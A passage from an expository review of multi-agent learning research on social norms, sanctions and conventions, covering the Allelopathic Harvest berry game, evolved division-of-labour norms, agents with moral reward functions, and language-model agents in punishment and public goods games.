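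When the agents trained only with one another, they all eventually planted red, which left nobody to punish, and they unlearned the value of zapping dissenters. The team therefore added agents that acted at random, first eight and later twelve, to supply the missing violations. Vinitsky and colleagues froze their classifiers in response to a similar problem.

The agents that preferred green used the same network, because the team had not found a way to train two kinds of agent to work together. The team described the result as "a really dominant red lover agent".

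The leading teams disagreed on whether to encourage punishment. MeltingTeam tried rewarding its agents for zapping, but got its best results without that reward and with a penalty for being hit. The teams also differed in their algorithms, rewards and training partners, so the contest can't isolate the effect of punishment.

The rookie team planned for its agents to recognise one another by colour and so avoid zapping allies. Once the field was uniform, they were to turn themselves blue by planting blue, an unpopular colour. But the developers had mixed up the codes for red and blue, discovered this only on the last day and did poorly in this game. If the plan had worked, the agents would have used colour to judge who was on the team, and they might have zapped a resident that followed its own convention perfectly.

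### Doing well at the residents' expense

Teams with a high focal return often left the background agents with a low one. Trivedi and colleagues found this problem particularly severe among hand-written policies. In another game, Territory: Rooms, two focal agents together eliminated the only background agent, then shared the territory.

The residents' return would help show whether visitors adopted the local convention or imposed their own, since the focal score could rise in either case. If the four visitors in scenario 0 accept green, the residents' harvest should stay high, but if they take over the field by zapping green planters, the residents lose berries and points.

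Leibo and colleagues proposed measuring the background agents' average return and how evenly they share it. Their equality measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2m \sum_i r_i^+}$$

Here $m$ is the number of background agents, and $r_i^+$ is agent $i$'s return, with negative returns counted as 0. If half the agents earn twice as much as the other half, as they would under equal sharing in an all-red field, $Q$ is still 0.83, so returns can differ greatly even when $Q$ looks high. The measure also treats an agent whose fines leave it at −50 at the end of an episode the same as one that ends at 0.

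### Which abilities predicted the scores

To find out what the entries were good at, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require, such as defending oneself or adapting as a visitor, and compared the labels with the scores of eight entries. A statistical model trained to predict the scores relied most on whether the focal agents were visitors and on whether the game was Clean Up or Territory: Rooms.

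A second, more interpretable model estimated a profile of abilities for each entry. All eight entries had low estimates for Allelopathic Harvest. The highest was for team_11's entry, which was weak at almost everything else, so by this model's estimates the contest winner was not the strongest of the eight in that environment.

The low estimates may reflect strong baselines rather than poor play by the entries. The organisers scaled the scores so that beating the best baseline gave a value above 1. If the baselines already did well in the berry field, even excellent agents could not score far above 1, while a game with weak baselines left room for very high scores. The model would then estimate a lower ability for the berry field than for the other game.

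Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest with a more detailed set of labels and did not include the game itself as a factor. Some low-scoring entries appeared better at following conventions and at reciprocity than some high-scoring ones. The high-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of the listed social abilities. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage.

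Their model assumes that an entry has a general chance of success, $\rho$, and a separate ability $\theta_j$ for each of seven social demands. Its expected score in a scenario is a product of seven numbers, one for each demand. The number is $\theta_j$ if the scenario makes that demand and $\rho$ if not. When a scenario requires only convention following, the expected score is therefore

$$\rho^6\,\theta_{\text{convention}}$$

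This assumption can penalise an entry for doing well elsewhere. Suppose that two entries both score 0.44 in such a scenario, but $\rho$ is 0.95 for one and 0.90 for the other. The model's estimate of convention-following ability would then be about 0.60 for the entry with the higher $\rho$ and about 0.83 for the other. The assumption could therefore explain part of the apparent advantage of low-scoring entries.

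The labels are even less informative about punishment. Every scenario labelled as requiring sanctioning was also labelled as requiring teaching, and vice versa, so Tešić and colleagues could not separate the two. The labels for ostracism, time pressure and choosing a partner also applied to exactly the same scenarios. No analysis of these scores could establish whether being good at punishing helped an entry.

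### Language models in related games

Newer work has put language models into other games of this kind. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) uses Clean Up and Commons Harvest. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses Clean Up and a harvesting game in which a zap sends an agent back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps.

The agents in *OpenSocialJax* can change their behaviour without changing their networks. At each step, the model receives a written description of what the agent sees and chooses an action. After each trial, it rewrites its notes into a short list of lessons and plans for the next trial. An agent like this could notice on its first visit to a green field that the residents keep replanting its red berries, and plan to leave the green berries alone next time.

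The standard versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest give every agent the same reward for an apple. Success in those games would therefore not show that an agent can accept a convention under which others earn more per apple than it does.

### Residents that cannot change their minds

Fixed background agents allow a fair comparison of many newcomers, because every newcomer meets the same residents. But the residents in scenario 0 would go on planting green even if it made them worse off. They can respond to visitors within an episode in ways they learned beforehand, perhaps by zapping them, but they can't learn from repeated visits to punish harder, tolerate red or give up green.

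A scenario therefore can't test whether a convention survives the arrival of agents that dislike it. Even if visitors turn most of the field red by the end of every episode, the next one starts with the original colours, and the same residents plant green again because their habits haven't changed.

Aggression can also look more successful against fixed residents than it would be over time against residents that kept learning. Fixed residents resist a visitor that zaps green planters no more in the thousandth episode than in the first. Residents that kept learning might start to strike first, avoid the visitor, or plant red when it is near. The visitor's reward could fall or rise depending on which of these they learned.

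Researchers could adapt the existing scenarios for such a test. They would place four visitors that prefer red among twelve green planters, let the residents keep training, and track the colours of the field over many episodes. In one version the visitors could also learn, and in another they would always plant red. A third version would replace the visitors with four more green planters to measure how much the convention drifts without visitors.

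## When complying is costly or agents disagree about what is wrong

An agent that prefers green berries has little to gain from replanting a field of red ones on its own. Compliance is harder to sustain when an agent would get more reward by abandoning its role, or when its reward comes from the act that others object to. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023) studied groups that need some members to do work that brings them no reward, in *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*.

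### Jobs that nobody wants

In the game Settlement Maintenance, agents sit on a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrap around, so each has eight neighbours. At every step, each agent picks one of four roles.

| Role | Points from the game | Use to the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 6, if enough agents nearby hunt too (at least five) | Makes the hunt possible |
| Forager | Fewer than a successful hunter, but no partners needed | None |
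| Cleaner | 0 | Stops waste from building up |
| Soldier | 0 | Protects them from raids |

Waste reduces what agents earn, by up to 6 points in the harshest setting, and a raid takes everything an agent has earned in that step. The agents are much simpler than the berry foragers. Each keeps a running estimate $Q$ of what a role earns, and after earning $r$ in that role it updates the estimate:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(r - Q)$$

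It usually picks the role with the highest estimate and now and then tries another.

After each step, neighbours sanction one another. A sanction in this game can be a payment or a punishment, and it moves points from one agent to another, whereas the beam in the berry games destroys points. A norm is a table of 16 numbers that sets how much an agent in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. Agents cannot give or lose more than they have. The preprint of the same work, *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), states this last condition backwards, so its procedure, read literally, would stop a hunter with 6 points from paying a neighbour 0.60.

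The agents learn their roles, while a separate search finds the norm. The search starts from a random table of rules, changes it slightly, lets a group learn under the new version, and keeps the change if the group's average payoff rises. A small deduction for each rule favours simple norms. Yaman and colleagues interpret this search as cultural evolution, in which norms that make groups prosper survive.

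Without sanctions, all the agents became foragers. Nobody cleaned or stood guard, the settlement deteriorated, and these groups earned the least of those compared. Groups with evolved norms came closest to the best arrangement found by a direct search over all the roles. They also did better than groups without sanctions whose members tried to maximise their neighbours' payoffs, or an equal mix of their own and their neighbours' payoffs.

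| Conditions | Example of an evolved norm |
|---|---|
| No waste, no raids | Each forager pays each neighbouring hunter 2.21 |
| Waste only | Each hunter takes 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and pays each neighbouring cleaner 0.60 |
| Raids only | Each hunter takes 1.76 from each neighbouring forager and pays each neighbouring soldier 0.24 |
| Some of both | Each hunter takes 2.28 from each neighbouring forager and pays each neighbouring cleaner 0.57 and soldier 0.42 |

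All four norms move points from foragers to hunters, which helps with the start-up problem. A lone hunter catches nothing, but if it takes 1.45 points from each of eight foragers around it, it collects 11.6 points, provided they have that much. Hunting is then worth trying before there are enough hunters to make a catch.

### A cleaner's pay before and after sanctions

This example uses the norm for waste only. A cleaner has eight successful hunters around it, and none of them is next to another cleaner. The figures below follow from the published rules and are not results from the paper.

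| | Before sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0 | 8 × 0.60 = 4.80 |
| Each hunter | 6 | 6 − 0.60 = 5.40 |
| Average of the nine | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The payments only redistribute points, so they don't change the average. The average is high because an agent cleans. Without the norm, waste eventually reaches 6 and wipes out everything that a forager or hunter earns, leaving all nine agents with nothing. The cleaner is therefore far better off under the norm, even though it earns 0.60 less than the hunters next to it.

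The two roles would pay equally at a payment $s$ for which

$$8s = 6 - s$$

or about 0.67. In the ten simple norms that the preprint lists for this setting, the transfer from a hunter to a cleaner lies between 0.57 and 0.64, so in this layout cleaners always earn slightly less. Some of the ten say that cleaners should punish hunters, which comes to the same thing, because the cleaner then takes the points that the hunter would otherwise have given it.

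A cleaner still has a reason to switch to hunting. If it switches while there is little waste, it earns nearly 6 points at first, compared with 4.80 for cleaning. But unless another agent takes over the cleaning, waste builds up and every agent's earnings fall towards zero.

The second game, Common Pasture, has a similar problem. Herders can graze greedily, graze considerately, or work to make the grass grow faster, which earns them nothing. Without sanctions, self-interested learners all grazed greedily and permanently destroyed the pasture. Under some evolved norms, herders paid workers even where the work had no effect on the grass, because workers were at least not grazing. But the search for norms often failed. When it favoured simple norms, it found one that kept the pasture alive in only 4 of 30 attempts in one of the five settings and 7 of 30 in another.

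### When the payments stop

Yaman and colleagues did not remove the sanctions from a group that had already learned its roles, but the rules suggest that the effect of doing so would differ by role. With no waste or raids, all agents eventually hunt, so the rule about foragers no longer applies to anyone. An agent that went back to foraging would earn less, so the group would not need the sanctions to keep this arrangement, though it needed them to reach it.

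Cleaners depend on continuing payments. If the hunters stopped paying, a cleaner's estimate of what cleaning earns would shrink by a tenth at every step, from 4.8 to below 1 in 15 steps. The cleaner would change roles as soon as its estimate for another role was higher.

Each hunter would gain by withholding its 0.60 points from the cleaner, which would still get 4.20 from the other seven and so would probably go on cleaning. If all eight hunters did this, the cleaner would get nothing. The model prevents this by having the group's norm determine every transfer, which no agent can refuse. Yaman and colleagues justify this rule by assuming a *metanorm*, a norm that members must enforce the group's other norms. They write that the right norm could then induce almost any behaviour, including harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that sanctions can make a disadvantageous role worth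 taking, but not that self-interested neighbours would keep imposing them.

Any agent could also become a hunter, so the norm applies to a role and no fixed group of agents has to lose under it. An agent that prefers green berries can't switch groups in this way, because it can change what it plants but not its preference. The difference is smaller in practice, because agents settle into stable roles even though they can choose again at every step, as Yaman and colleagues note in the preprint. They suggest using the model to study social stratification.

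### Agents rewarded for different kinds of conduct

The agents in the settlement are all rewarded for points. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) instead gives agents different reward functions to represent different ideas of what is right. The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

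Selfish agents learn from these points. The other types learn only from a moral reward, and the table gives its value in each case.

| Type of agent | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian (total points) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Anti-utilitarian | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
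| Inequality | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggression | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The equality reward is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two players' points. Two other types have rewards that depend on what the partner did in its previous game. A *deontological* agent, which follows a rule whatever the consequences, loses 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in that game, and a *malicious deontological* agent gains 5 for the same act.

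A utilitarian agent gets more reward by cooperating whatever its partner does, and an anti-utilitarian agent gets more by defecting. An equality agent only has to match its partner's choice, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game for two such agents, and mutual defection is as good as mutual cooperation.

### Why moral disagreement differs from a taste for one berry

At the usual taste ratio, agents with different tastes in berries would all prefer any complete convention to an untouched field. But no second-best arrangement suits both a utilitarian agent and an anti-utilitarian one, because whatever raises one's reward lowers the other's by the same amount.

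Fines can deter an agent from planting green, but they may have no effect on agents with moral rewards. An aggression agent receives a reward of 5 for defecting, and its reward does not depend on points, so it would keep defecting even if a neighbour could fine it 100 points each time. Exclusion could still affect such an agent, since it needs someone to play with to defect.

Earlier experiments varied *social value orientation*, which is how an agent wants rewards divided between itself and others. Agents with different orientations disagree about shares, but they all judge an outcome by who gets how much. Deontological and aggression agents, by contrast, reward or penalise themselves for the act itself. According to Tennant and colleagues, the earlier experiments found that agents trained in mixed populations coped particularly well with a variety of situations, while populations of only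 altruists earned more in total but shared the rewards less equally.

### Which mixes cooperate

Tennant and colleagues built nine populations of 16 agents. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the eight other types. They trained each population 20 times, with 30,000 episodes per run.

| Majority | Level of cooperation in the whole population |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | About 70%, reached slowly |
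| Kindness | About 70%, after a dip to 60% |
| Deontological | About 60% |
| Equality | Lower than with the other well-meaning majorities |
| Anti-utilitarian | Lowest of all |

With a utilitarian majority, ten of the 16 agents, or 62.5 per cent, have a moral reward that makes cooperation the best or safest choice (eight utilitarian, one kind and one deontological). A cooperation level of 70 per cent is therefore less impressive than it looks. The other six agents have changed little, and the selfish one ended up cooperating only about 10 per cent of the time.

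The selfish agent cooperated most among equality agents, at close to 40 per cent. Equality agents see only a partner's last move and are rewarded for matching its next one. If they learn to copy the last move, a selfish agent will earn 3 points a game from them if it keeps cooperating and 1 if it keeps defecting. This would be a kind of punishment, although the equality agents do not aim to deter anyone. Tennant and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the equality agents themselves cooperated about 40 per cent of the time.

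### Exclusion by choosing other partners

In each episode, every agent first sees what all the others did last time and chooses one of them to play with. The group can therefore punish defectors without fines, by not choosing them.

Exclusion is only partial here, because an agent that nobody chooses still chooses a partner itself. Each episode has 16 two-player games, so an agent plays two on average, one with a partner it chose and one with an agent that chose it. If all the others cooperate and avoid defectors, a cooperator earns about 6 points per episode from two games, and a shunned defector earns 4 from one. Avoiding defectors would therefore be enough to make defection less profitable than cooperation, as long as everybody did it. If just one cooperator per episode chose to play with the defector, the defector would earn 8.

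Tennant and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which being able to choose partners led purely selfish agents to cooperate. In the mixed populations, some agents preferred defectors as partners. Deontological agents learned to cooperate almost every time, but they tended to choose anti-utilitarian and aggression agents, which exploited them.

Their reward explains this odd choice. All agents act at random 5 per cent of the time in the dilemma, so even a perfectly trained deontological agent defects by accident in about 2.5 per cent of its games. These accidents lower its moral reward by an average of 0.125 per game against a regular cooperator, but not at all against a regular defector. The agent gives up 3 points a game to avoid this small loss, because those points do not count towards its reward.

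Populations with a deontological, utilitarian or kind majority each have ten agents inclined to cooperate, but the table shows that those with a deontological majority cooperate about ten percentage points less than the other two. Tennant and colleagues explain that agents kept choosing the defectors, who kept defecting. Across all the populations, deontological agents earned the fewest points, and no agent penalised those that exploited them.

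Agents can follow a norm strictly and still undermine its enforcement. The deontological rule governs how an agent treats cooperators but doesn't require it to avoid defectors, and deontological agents chose defectors as partners more often than they chose each other. Anti-utilitarian agents avoided the deontological majority, because playing with such reliable cooperators made it hard to keep the total payoff low.

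### Language-model agents that punish

There appears to be no published experiment with reinforcement learners or language models in which a group enforces a norm that disadvantages a fixed subset of its members, and those members can resist, retaliate or leave. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include parts of this design.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) measured retaliation, among other things, in language-model agents playing a public goods game. Players in this game decide how many tokens to put into a common pool and can then pay to punish one another. The option to punish lowered the agents' final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size, whereas it raised contributions by about twelve tokens in the human study used for comparison.

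Unlike human free-riders, who often retaliate against the cooperators who punish them, the agents did not strike back. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. Enforcers in such a group face little risk of retaliation, but their punishment did not make the others contribute more. These agents are therefore a poor model of the losers in a berry field, which learn from every fine.

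Punishment did change behaviour in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), where agents followed assigned strategies but could switch between rounds. Some strategies required an agent to punish both defectors and those who failed to punish, much like the metanorm that Yaman and colleagues assume. The agents reliably identified whom to punish, but when the language model itself decided how severe punishment should be, defectors had taken over the population by the second iteration. When the experimenters set harsher punishments, the agents gave up defection and adopted cooperative strategies. A group can therefore agree on whom to punish and still fail to stop defection because its punishments are too mild.

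In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents compete for a limited total reward and receive the norms in writing. They can report one another, and under the simplest mechanism a reported agent is permanently removed and earns nothing more. These rules give agents a reason to make false reports. If five agents share 100 points equally, each gets 20, and removing one raises the others' shares to 25, whether or not the removed agent broke a norm. An agent that expects to be reported also has a reason to report first. The berry foragers' beam has the same weakness. The paper then explores more robust mechanisms.

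In Wynn and colleagues' test of arbitrary group rules, agents that were good at following the rules also tended to copy behaviour that served no purpose, and kept copying it even when the experimenters penalised them for it. So if a language-model agent follows a rule that disadvantages it, it is hard to tell whether the agent is responding to the sanction or imitating the others.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) tries to separate such causes. It measures agents' empirical and normative expectations, in Bicchieri's sense, and removes possible mechanisms to see which ones a norm depends on. It also tests norms against agents that set out to disrupt them. Such resistance can succeed without any punishment. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which a small minority of language-model agents kept pushing another convention and, once the minority was large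 enough, converted the whole group. Those agents were committed from the start, so the experiments do not show whether agents that merely lose from a convention would hold out long enough to change it.

### Leaving the group

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language-model agents play a public goods game in which they can avoid punishment by choosing, each round, to join an institution without sanctions instead of one with them. Each agent then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Members of the institution with sanctions also get extra tokens, which they can spend on rewarding or punishing one another. All the agents face the same payoffs, so those that leave this institution do so to escape enforcement, not because its norm suits other agents' preferences better than their own.

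Agents that stay out of a joint effort may still interfere with it. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes models in which "loners" take no part in a public good but punish those who contribute, which keeps cooperators from displacing the loners. The models concern strategies that spread through a population, not agents that learn. Punishment of contributors was also common in experiments with sixteen groups of human participants from different places, and in some groups it cancelled out the benefit of punishment altogether.

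No agent can leave the field in Allelopathic Harvest. The earlier payoff calculation gives an idea of what would happen if some could. Suppose that $k$ of the 16 agents, all of which prefer green, take their share of 24 sites each, fence it off and plant it entirely in green. If only the plants inside the fence affect how fast their berries ripen, each of these agents earns

$$1000 \times \frac{2 \times 0.0000025 \times (24k)^2}{k} = 2.88\,k$$

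per 1,000 steps. An agent that leaves alone gets about 3, compared with 23 if it stays in an all-red field. If all eight agents that prefer green leave together, each gets 23, exactly what it earned before. Without fines, then, they have no reason to go. With one fine per 1,000 steps, staying is worth only 13, and a group of five would already do better on its own.

Fines that make individual dissenters comply could therefore drive them out as a group, if they could coordinate. The agents that prefer red would lose most from the split. If all eight dissenters left, each remaining agent's reward would fall from 46 to 23. The agents that prefer red would do better to share some of their reward to keep the dissenters in the group, as the hunters share theirs with their cleaners. If each agent that prefers red gave 5 points per 1,000 steps to one that prefers green, the giver would earn 41 and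 the receiver 28, and both would be better off than after a split. The berry game has no action for giving points away, so its agents could not learn to do this.
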